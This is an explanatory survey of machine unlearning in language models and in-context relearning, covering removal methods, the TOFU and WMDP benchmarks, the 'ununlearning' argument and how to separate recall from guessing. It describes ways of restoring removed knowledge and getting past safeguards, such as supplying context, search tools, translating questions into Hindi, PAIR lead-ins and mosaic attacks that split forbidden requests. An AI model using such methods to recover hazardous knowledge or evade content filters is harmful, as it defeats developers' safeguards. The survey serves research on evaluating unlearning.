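# In-context relearning: how unlearned language models regain removed knowledge from supplied text and examples

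## What is unlearning, and how can a prompt undo it?

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. The aim may be to stop a model from reciting a copyrighted novel or repeating personal details someone wants removed. Unlearning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. But a model's answers also depend on its prompt, so a passage, a hint or a few solved questions placed there can restore performance that unlearning removed, without changing the weights. Researchers call this in-context relearning.

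### Weights and prompts

Suppose someone asks a model to name Harry Potter's two best friends, with no other text in the prompt. The model can answer only from its weights. Training on the novels and the many texts about them has made "Ron" and "Hermione" the likely next words. If the person first pastes in a page where the two friends appear, the model can take the names from the page instead. Everything in the prompt before the answer counts as context. Testers use closed-book tests, which give the model only the question, and open-book tests, which first give it a source text containing the answer. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) run both on unlearned models in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, calling them direct and contextual question answering.

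In-context learning is the ability behind the open-book result, and it covers tasks as well as facts. *In-Context Unlearning* (2023), by Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, gives the usual formal definition. A pretrained model $f_\theta$, with fixed weights $\theta$, receives an optional instruction, $L$ example inputs with their labels, and then an unlabeled query. Given four film reviews marked positive or negative, a capable model can usually label a fifth as positive or negative without being trained for the task, but the effect lasts only for that prompt. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) contrasts this with fine-tuning, where further training on new examples updates the weights, so the change lasts.

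Unlearning changes a model's weights to remove knowledge, but it is meant to preserve in-context learning, because a model that could no longer follow its prompt would be useless for most purposes. In-context learning also lets the model regain the removed knowledge from its prompt.

### Why remove knowledge, and what counts as removed

Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, cite the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA, which give people a right to have their information deleted on request. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consider a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, and they expect most deletion requests to concern documents rare in the training data. Copyright is another motive. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, point to lawsuits model developers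 already faced over their training text.

For hazardous knowledge, developers mostly rely on training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the knowledge available to anyone whose prompt gets around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that an unlearned model is safer because it lacks the knowledge the attacker wants, even after such an attack.

Whether in-context relearning is a fault depends on why the knowledge was removed. Peng and colleagues deal with material that is harmless but protected, such as book chapters or a user's own records. The law may require developers to remove this material from the model's weights, but a user may still legitimately paste it into a prompt and expect a sensible answer. When the removed knowledge is dangerous, the developer wants the model to remain unable to use it, so a prompt that restores it defeats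 the purpose of unlearning.

Ideally, unlearning leaves a model as if it had never trained on the removed material. Zhang and colleagues define this by splitting the training data into a forget set, the material to remove, and a retain set, on which performance must hold up. The unlearned model should behave like one trained only on the retain set. That model is also the natural baseline for experiments with prompts, because it shows how a model responds to a given context when it lacks the facts. Retraining a model for each removal request takes far too much computation. By Eldan and Russinovich's figure, pretraining Llama2-7b, a small model from Meta, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while their approximate unlearning method took about one.

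*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) defines unlearning more strictly, requiring that nobody can recover the information from the model by fine-tuning, probing its internals or any other strategy. A model can answer plain questions as if it had never been trained on the information and still fail this test.

### How the main methods work

Most methods fine-tune the original model on a sum of two terms:

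$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Training minimizes the sum of a forget term and a retain term, with $\alpha$ setting the balance between them. The forget term falls as the model moves away from the material in the forget set. The retain term falls as the model does well on the retain set, or as it stays close to the original model on that set. Some versions drop the retain term. The methods differ mainly in how they make the model forget.

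**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards. A language model normally learns by lowering $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Gradient ascent raises that quantity on the forget set $F$, which is the same as lowering

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

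The loss used in gradient ascent has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show, for a simple classifier, that the gradient keeps a constant size even after the probability of the answer has dropped to nearly zero, so each further step changes the weights about as much as the last. They call the outcome catastrophic collapse, in which the model produces gibberish and becomes useless on everything else. Eldan and Russinovich point out another problem. If a character in the novels says "My name is Harry", penalizing the last word does little to remove the plot, and it damages the model's grasp of what normally follows "my name is". Maini and colleagues found that a variant called gradient difference, which adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, did better than ascent alone.

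**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It lowers the probability of each forget-set answer relative to the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Because of the 1 inside the logarithm, the loss can no longer fall below zero, and its gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=1$, an answer at a tenth of its old probability gets a weight of about 0.18. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the method becomes gradient ascent again.

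Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly. It still collapses eventually. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained both methods for longer on another benchmark, and both collapsed, NPO later, so the user has to stop training at the right moment. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO's objective also never specifies what the model should answer instead.

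**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** leaves the answers alone and works on activations, the internal numbers that a model computes for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Li and colleagues choose a layer, draw one random unit vector $u$, and train the model so that its activations $h_\theta(t)$ on forget-set text move towards a scaled-up copy of that vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

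Here $c$ sets the scale and $|x|$ is the number of tokens. The retain term has the same shape, with the original model's activations in place of $c\,u$. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the later layers cannot make use of such large activations, so the model answers badly. Only three layers' weights change, and they themselves allow that RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it removes it. (Circuit breaking, a related method, trains activations on unwanted text to become orthogonal to what they were.)

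**Relabelling** methods give the model something else to predict. UNDIAL starts from the original model's logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, and subtracts a fixed amount $\gamma$ from the score of the token $x_t$ that the model should forget:

$$z_{\text{adjusted}}=z_{\text{original}}-\gamma\,e_{x_t}$$

where $e_{x_t}$ is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. A softmax turns the adjusted scores into probabilities, and the model trains to match them. Because the target never moves, training has somewhere to stop. Dong and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model, with MAUVE, a measure of text quality on which higher is better. Raising $\gamma$ from 10 to 30 moved the score only from 0.450 to 0.437, while the strongest gradient-ascent setting drove it to 0.004. The untouched model scored 0.718, so the stability was not free.

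*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) classifies methods differently, treating rejection-based unlearning as a separate family alongside methods like NPO and methods that disturb representations. Maini and colleagues' version of rejection-based unlearning trains the model to reply that it does not know. But *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses gradient ascent, NPO and RMU as its representative methods, and most of the evidence on undoing unlearning with prompts concerns these or closely related methods.

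### What the models have to forget

**TOFU**, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, with 20 pairs for each. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the authors from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. They fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then apply an unlearning method meant to remove 1, 5 or 10 percent of them (2, 10 or 20 authors). Because the authors are invented, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. It is also easy to produce a comparison model that was never trained on the pairs to be removed, by fine-tuning a second copy of the original model on only the remaining pairs, called the retain set.

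The benchmark measures forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with the never-trained model. For each question, it computes a truth ratio, which compares the probability of several wrong answers with that of a reworded correct answer. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried did well on this test while keeping the model usable. They also report ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning on the authors and 0.98 after, so a model that knows nothing about them can still score about a third. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed of the field.

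**WMDP** is a proxy test for hazardous knowledge, with 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be close to dangerous material without containing it. Guessing gives 25 percent. Unlearning methods train on documents about the subject rather than on the questions, usually with Wikipedia text as the retain set. Li and colleagues removed only biology and cybersecurity, because they doubted that removing chemistry was worth the loss of general ability. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, RMU cut accuracy from 63.7 to 31.2 percent in biology and from 44.0 to 28.2 percent in cybersecurity. The score on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent, though knowledge of neighboring subjects such as introductory virology dropped sharply. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still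 uses WMDP. Unlike TOFU, WMDP has no comparison model that never learned the material, because models pick it up during pretraining on huge collections of text, so researchers usually compare against the 25 percent guessing rate.

**"Who's Harry Potter"** is a published version of Llama2-7b that Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned to forget the novels. They relabelled each token in the books with an estimate of what a model without knowledge of Harry Potter would have predicted, using two methods. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and lowered the scores of tokens to which this copy gave a higher probability than the original did. Second, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggest generic substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The original model's predictions on the text with these substitutes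 then served as labels for the real text.

The fine-tuned model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with a talking cat and a dragon, and its scores on common benchmarks barely change. But these odd completions are a poor guide to what the model still knows. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a wider set of tests and found that it did about as well as the original on question-answering tasks about Harry Potter.

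### Three kinds of context

In-context relearning is the recovery of removed knowledge or performance through the prompt alone, without changing the model's weights. Relearning by fine-tuning has the same goal, but changes the weights by training the unlearned model a little further. "In-context unlearning" instead uses the prompt to make a model act as if it had forgotten something that its weights still hold, for example by flipping the labels of chosen examples.

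*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the material for in-context relearning as book summaries or relevant background information. This description covers two cases that should be distinguished, because a summary may or may not contain the answer to the question that follows it. For example, one question from TOFU is about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author from Kuwait City whose most famous books include *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. The question gives the first title and asks for the other. Suppose that an unlearned model gets it wrong when the prompt contains only the question.

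A prompt might instead give the model five solved high-school physics questions as few-shot examples, which contain nothing about Al-Kuwaiti or his books. Doshi and Stickland use solved multiple-choice questions from an unrelated subject in this way to encourage the model to answer. If the model then names *Le Petit Sultan*, the title came from its weights. A correct answer on a multiple-choice test is weaker evidence, because the examples may only have led the model to pick an option instead of producing nonsense. Few-shot examples can also be about the removed subject, in which case they supply information as well as a pattern.

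Related context is on the subject but lacks the answer. The prompt might give Al-Kuwaiti's date of birth, describe how his French writing draws on his childhood in Kuwait, and mention *Promise by the Seine*, without naming his other book, *Le Petit Sultan*. A correct answer again indicates that the title came from the weights, because it would be very hard to guess. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2024) tested this example with fine-tuning instead of a prompt. After gradient ascent, the model gave the title as "Tensor Law". After further training on question-answer pairs that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, it gave *Le Petit Sultan* again. The paper suggests that a prompt might have the same effect but does not test this.

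Answer-bearing context contains the fact itself, as in a prompt that names Al-Kuwaiti as the author of *Le Petit Sultan* before asking the question. A correct answer is no evidence that the fact survived in the weights, since a model never trained on the fact could also copy the title from the prompt. For the same reason, some researchers argue that even perfect removal is not enough to keep a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt.

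## Can even perfect removal stop a model from using what it is told?

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning*, a short conceptual paper with no experiments, that even perfect removal cannot stop a model from using what it is told. They use "ununlearning" to mean putting knowledge into a model through its prompt after a developer has removed it, or when the model never learned it. If a model learns well from its prompt, they argue, no unlearning method can by itself stop it from doing what its developer forbids.

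### Privacy and content regulation

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two purposes of unlearning, privacy and content regulation, and the argument applies only to the second. Unlearning for privacy starts from a forget set and succeeds if the result is indistinguishable from a model retrained without it. Exact methods guarantee this, and inexact methods approximate it to save computation. Unlearning for content regulation starts from something the developer does not want the model to be able to do. The developer must remove whatever knowledge makes it possible, but may not know which training documents that knowledge came from.

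If a company retrains its model without a customer's records and an employee later pastes one into a prompt, the model can summarize it and still meet the privacy definition of unlearning, which concerns only training data. But the summary is a failure if the aim was to stop the model from discussing the material at all. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) call privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning because it deals with specific, identifiable data. They consider it much harder to control what a model can do.

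### Tigers and zebras

Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which a model can derive from them. Their example has six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped, gallops) and three theorems:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{cat} &= \text{ear} \wedge \text{eye} \wedge \text{tail}\\
\text{tiger} &= \text{cat} \wedge \text{big} \wedge \text{striped}\\
\text{zebra} &= \text{big} \wedge \text{striped} \wedge \text{gallops}
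\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and". Suppose the developer forbids any reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", and it needs the last two for zebras. If a user writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove "striped" too, but then the model would also lose the concept of a zebra, which is a permitted subject. The paper's realistic example is school chemistry, where a developer wants the model to help with homework but dangerous conclusions can follow from the same basic facts.

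The general claim uses $M$ for the original model, $\hat{X}$ for the forbidden knowledge and $\hat{M}$ for the model after unlearning:

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt}+\hat{X})$$

With a suitable prompt, then, the unlearned model gives the same results on the forbidden material as the original did. The paper does not define "$\approx$" or limit what the prompt may contain, so the formula covers two different situations. In one, the prompt contains everything the developer removed, and the model only has to read it. In the other, as in the tiger example, the user supplies a one-line definition and the model works out the rest from what it has kept. The second is more troubling for a developer because the user gets back more information than they supplied.

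Even exact unlearning does not stop a model from using what it is told. A model that never saw anything about tigers in training is perfectly unlearned by the usual standard, yet it can use a definition of tigers in its prompt as well as any other model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) saw the same with real models, which answered well from supplied biology passages although their developers had filtered the subject out of the training data. Shumailov and colleagues add that imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse.

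That last step seems too strong, because a never-trained model is the best possible outcome only if the goal is to resemble a model that never saw the data. RMU, for example, disrupts a model's activations on forget-set text, and similar text in a prompt might trigger the same disruption. A model treated this way could be worse at using a supplied passage than one that never learned the subject. Shumailov and colleagues themselves call for a limit of this kind on the model's reasoning, one that holds whatever the prompt contains.

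### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if someone can supply the missing knowledge, the model can use it, and the remaining knowledge is too useful to remove. These are empirical questions, although the last also depends on how much damage to permitted uses a developer will accept.

An unlearned model can get removed facts through tools, without the user typing them into the prompt. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave unlearned models access to tools such as web search. On MUSE Books, a test of knowledge from copyrighted books, unlearning with NPO cut the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools brought it back to 29.8. On RWKU, which asks about public figures, the score fell from 57.7 to 44.6, then rose to 68.6 with tools, above the original model's score without them. The original model scored 74.6 on RWKU with tools, so these scores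 are weak evidence of what NPO left in the weights.

Information about public figures and published books is easy to supply, but a private person's records may not be. A search tool cannot find them if they appear nowhere online, and a user who does not already have them cannot paste them into the prompt. A company that runs its own model can also restrict the model's tools, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. Chen and colleagues assume an adversary who chooses both the prompts and the tools.

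How well a model can use what it is told depends on how much it has to learn. Shumailov and colleagues limit their conclusion to models with strong in-context learning and accept that a description does not always enable a model to perform a task perfectly. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harder material than a definition. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that models were very unlikely to have seen in training, such as the legal system of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Ten leading models solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. The average was 11.8 percent on tasks that required a model to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. Many failures came from models ignoring what was in the context.

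Without the contexts, the success rate was below 1 percent, so the models were learning from their prompts. But they were far from behaving as if they had mastered the material. These models are about a year old, and current ones probably do better.

On small, self-contained problems, a prompt can work better than training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared the two on syllogisms built from nonsense words, where a model that had seen none of the facts scored at chance. Fine-tuning on the facts improved the score somewhat, and putting them in the prompt improved it much more. The "$\approx$" in the formula can therefore be wrong in either direction. An unlearned model given a few facts in its prompt may reason about them better than a model that learned them in training, but a whole discipline may be too much to learn from a prompt.

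### Could a developer remove the supporting knowledge too?

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied this with invented families. Suppose a model must forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, the rules of their dataset give the answer back. They call a fact $k$ deeply unlearned if it no longer follows from what remains:

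$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U_k,\ \mathcal{R})$$

$\mathcal{K}$ is the set of all facts the model contained before unlearning, $U_k$ is the set the method removed, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of 48 rules about family relationships. $\Omega$ is the set of all facts one can deduce from the remaining ones with those rules.

In tests on four models, four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, could remove a target fact without much damage. To remove a single target fact and enough of its supporting facts, the methods had to erase more than 20 percent of the unrelated facts. Results were better on the larger models.

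This supports the zebra argument only in part. In the family example, a perfectly precise method could break the deduction by removing just one of the two supporting facts, so the heavy losses come from imprecise methods. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses the problem of choosing which supporting facts to remove. A model would lose very little by forgetting whom Camila married, but a great deal by forgetting school chemistry. Precise removal also doesn't help against a prompt. If the developer removes the marriage and a user mentions it, a capable model can combine it with what it still knows about Wyatt's father.

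O'Brien and colleagues supply some evidence on the other side. One of their filters removed more than 8 percent of the pretraining documents to keep out a sensitive part of biology, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities on standard benchmarks, though they warn that such benchmarks may miss some effects. At least for that subject, a developer could remove a lot of specialist knowledge with little harm to the model's other abilities. But a developer cannot remove the general ability to read a passage and answer questions about it. That ability is nearly all the model needs when the prompt contains the answer, so this premise is strongest for such prompts. For cases like the tiger example, it has to be argued subject by subject.

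### What does someone who already has the text gain?

The main objection is that ununlearning may be real but harmless. To restore forbidden knowledge, a user must already have it or be able to find it, so it is unclear why they would need the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that where a model could find the material with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably adds little.

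Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) give the usual account of how a model can help someone who already has instructions in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a position paper by machine-learning and legal scholars. The model can explain parts the person doesn't understand, or fill in a missing step that is harmless in itself. They also mention the comparison with a search engine, but leave open whether the model's extra help is large enough to matter.

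There is direct evidence that explanation helps, at least with harmless texts. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports a Google experiment with 4,563 people and 31 texts from fields such as law, finance and biomedicine. Some people read the original texts and others read versions simplified by a model. Those who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions. The gain was small, but these readers could not ask the model questions.

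Studies have found different effects of model access on novices working on sensitive biology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that people with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate on benchmark tasks as people with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of those with models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A later pooled analysis estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but the range around that estimate included no effect.

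Neither study settles the objection, because the models in both had their own knowledge of biology in addition to what participants gave them. A proper test would give every participant the same text, but give half of them a model that had never been trained on the subject. Until someone runs that test, the objection looks strong when the user already has a complete answer and the model only repeats it, but much weaker when the user has a fragment and the model derives the rest, as in the tiger example.

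### Filtering, and what the law asks for

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need content filtering, which screens queries to a model and its responses. They do not expect filtering to catch everything, because whether a query is harmful can depend on its context, and a "mosaic attack" splits a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless. They also consider teaching the model that some knowledge is off limits. The developer would then have to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user could learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

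Cooper and colleagues point out that a filter must be able to recognize Spiderman in order to block him, so a system with a filter still contains some of the knowledge that unlearning removed from the model. Developers also cannot enforce filters on a model with public weights, because the filters are part of the software around it. Filtering is therefore unavailable where users have the most control over the prompt.

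Some developers of removal methods accept this limit and treat removal as one safeguard among several. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a way to confine chosen knowledge to removable parts of a model, says its method is probably vulnerable to ununlearning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their weights private could even benefit, by leaving sensitive knowledge out of the model and letting it consult a database of that knowledge only for trusted users.

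Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to law and distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's data. A user then enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers their health from what it learned about similar people. Retraining may be enough if the complaint was that the company had trained on the data without consent, but it doesn't solve the problem if the complaint was that the model reveals private facts. So ununlearning can matter for privacy too, although Shumailov and colleagues leave privacy out of their argument.

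Cooper and colleagues doubt that better methods will close this gap soon. They expect courts and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts to remove the data and suppress related outputs, rather than impose massive fines just because a model can still produce something close to the removed data.

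## How can recovered knowledge be told apart from reading and guessing?

When added text raises an unlearned model's score, the cause is often unclear. Suppose the model picks *Le Petit Sultan* on a multiple-choice question only when the prompt includes a page about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. It may have read the title on the page, or the page may have helped it recall the title. It may have inferred the answer, for instance from a remark that one of his books is about a young ruler, or guessed. Or it may have produced gibberish without the page and started choosing options with it, and even random choices get about a quarter of the questions right on a four-option test.

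Only recall shows that unlearning left the fact in the weights. To isolate it, researchers have to compare several models and several prompts.

### Comparing models and prompts

The fullest design gives the same questions to the original model, the unlearned model and a never-trained model, each with four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Original model | Unlearned model | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
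| Question only | Knowledge before unlearning | Knowledge still within easy reach | Guessing, shortcuts and general knowledge |
| Unrelated text added | Effect of a longer prompt | The same effect, plus any return to answering | Effect of the prompt's format alone |
| Related text without the answer | How far hints help a model that knows the subject | Recall, inference and leaked answers | Inference and leaked answers |
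| Text with the answer | Reading, with knowledge to draw on | Reading after unlearning | Reading without prior knowledge |

Unrelated text, such as the solved physics questions that Doshi and Stickland put in some prompts, shows how much of a rise has nothing to do with the removed subject. If related text raises the unlearned model's score further, the extra could come from recall, inference or a leaked answer. The never-trained model can benefit from the last two but has nothing to recall, so its gain is the amount to subtract:

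$$\text{recall} \approx (U_{\text{related}}-U_{\text{unrelated}})-(N_{\text{related}}-N_{\text{unrelated}})$$

Here $U$ and $N$ are the scores of the unlearned and never-trained models.

The original model needs to be tested with the same prompts as the unlearned one, because a new way of asking can raise any model's score. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked their models each question in 15 paraphrases, with and without solved questions from the retain set in the prompt, and counted a fact as remembered if the model answered any version correctly. Scores rose by up to 43 percent for unlearned models, but also by 31 percent for the original.

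Comparison with a model retrained without the removed material can help show whether an unlearned model's correct answers are evidence of hidden knowledge. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison for models that take images as well as text. It looked for questions that unlearned models got wrong in their original form but right in every variant, a pattern that could suggest hidden knowledge. The study found no sign of such knowledge, because the unlearned models answered the variants correctly about as often as the retrained model.

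Hu and colleagues ran a similar check on relearning by fine-tuning. They took Phi-1.5, a small model that had never seen TOFU, and trained it on the same text they had used to restore book titles in an unlearned model. Phi-1.5 named none of the titles, while the unlearned model reached 40 percent, so the unlearned model could not have learned the titles from that text alone. They report no such check for WMDP. For that test, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built come closest to a model never trained on the relevant material, though the filters may have missed some documents.

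A score that doesn't rise is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) notes that such tests measure a model's tendency to use the knowledge, so they can miss knowledge that it has but doesn't use. A different prompt might still elicit that knowledge.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, each with $m$ options. Its expected accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/m$. Solving for $k$ gives

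$$k=\frac{a-1/m}{1-1/m}$$

In an invented example with four answer options, the original model scores 0.70, so its $k$ is 0.60. The unlearned model scores 0.25 on the bare questions, which gives a $k$ of zero. With a related passage in the prompt, it scores 0.40, and its $k$ is 0.20. By this measure, the model has regained a third of the knowledge above chance. Comparing the raw scores, 0.40 and 0.70, would put the share at more than half.

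Now suppose that a never-trained model also scores 0.25 on the bare questions and gets the same passage. If it then scores 0.40 too, the passage accounts for the whole rise, and there is no evidence of recall by the unlearned model. If it scores 0.34 instead, its $k$ is 0.12, which leaves 0.08 for recall, or about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge. This estimate assumes that both models use the passage equally well. If unlearning has made the model worse at reading about the subject, true recall could be higher.

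Small tests make such differences hard to trust. At an accuracy of 0.40 on 100 questions, the standard error of $k$ is about 0.065, nearly as large as the 0.08 in the example. With the 1,273 questions in WMDP's biology section, the standard error is about 0.018.

The guessing rate also depends on the test format. Singh and colleagues note that many TOFU questions need only a yes or no, so a model that knows nothing gets half of them right. Allowing repeated attempts raises the rate further. If a model without the knowledge guesses independently among four options, it will be right at least once in ten attempts 94 percent of the time. Because Singh and colleagues count the best of many attempts, they need questions that are hard to guess, and they wrote a new set whose answers are specific names, dates and places.

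### When the model doesn't answer

The correction assumes that the model always picks an option. Unlearned models often refuse or produce gibberish, and if testers count these responses as wrong, accuracy can fall far below chance. Doshi and Stickland therefore also report accuracy on the questions a model actually answered. After they applied LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, to Llama-3-8B, the model scored 3.0 percent on WMDP biology, which gives a meaningless $k$ of −0.29. It scored 59.4 percent on the questions it answered, which implies that it answered only about 5 percent of the test.

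When Doshi and Stickland translated the questions into Hindi, the score rose more than tenfold, to 37.4 percent. The whole gain came from the model answering more questions, about 77 percent of them, since its accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.4 to 48.6 percent. That accuracy was still much better than chance, so the model had kept some of the knowledge. It is harder to work out how much of it the earlier prompt had hidden. Applying the correction for guessing to answered questions alone gives 0.46 before translation and 0.31 after, but the few questions that the model answered at first may have been the easiest.

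Testers can prevent refusals by counting the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, but a damaged model may favor one position regardless of the question. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and some models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods chose it very often. As a control, they replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. They also shuffled the order of the options, and the rate at which these models chose "I don't know" fell towards chance, showing that the models had mostly been choosing a position.

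Something similar probably happened in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027). With solved questions in the prompt, Llama-3-8B scored exactly 24.67 percent on WMDP biology whether it had been unlearned with RMU or with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. Both versions also scored exactly 25 percent on a set of 100 harmless biology questions. Random guessing would rarely produce matching scores on both sets, so the models were probably choosing the same letter every time. A model that does this scores about 25 percent whether or not the knowledge is still in its weights.

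The order of the options can also inflate the original model's score, making it seem that there was more knowledge to lose. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, rotating the options cut one original model's score from 0.99 to 0.88 because the model had partly memorized where the right answers were. The retrained model's score didn't change.

### When the context gives the answer away

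Related context is a fair test of recall only if it doesn't contain the answer. Hu and colleagues criticize an earlier relearning experiment for not meeting this condition. In that experiment, Lynch and colleagues trained a model on the first three Harry Potter books, then asked it questions that the books answer directly, such as who Harry's friends are.

For their experiments on WMDP, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a test question and asked it to write at least three paragraphs of general knowledge about the things the question mentioned. They instructed it, in capital letters, not to include the answer. In case it did so anyway, they then gave GPT-4 the question and the finished text and asked it to check for the answer. If the text contained the answer, GPT-4 removed that part and rewrote the text. They used the results for fine-tuning, but the same procedure could supply text for a prompt.

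A filter like this should catch most answers that the text states outright, but hints are harder to catch. Diamant and colleagues had both problems with PAIR, an automated method in which one model writes and refines a lead-in to draw an answer out of another. Sometimes the lead-in stated the answer, so they checked whether the response merely repeated a fact from the prompt. They dropped PAIR from their final evaluation because in other cases the lead-in only nudged the model towards the right option.

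Multiple-choice tests are especially sensitive to hints, because a hint can raise the score just by ruling out wrong options. If it rules out two of four, a model that recalls nothing will get half the questions right by guessing, and the formula will give a $k$ of 0.33. A never-trained model given the same text would show the same rise, so testing one can also reveal leaks that a filter has missed.

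### Questions a model can answer without the knowledge

Even without any context, a model that lacks the knowledge may score well above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP biology. When they gave three models only the answer options, without the questions, the models scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guesses.

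Removing those 405 left a stricter set of 868 questions, called WMDP-Bio Robust. A second set, WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, has 1,076 questions and leaves the options out of the prompt, so the model cannot compare them. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and takes the most probable one. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that don't work in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent on the full test, 43.2 percent on the robust set and 36.3 percent on the cloze set.

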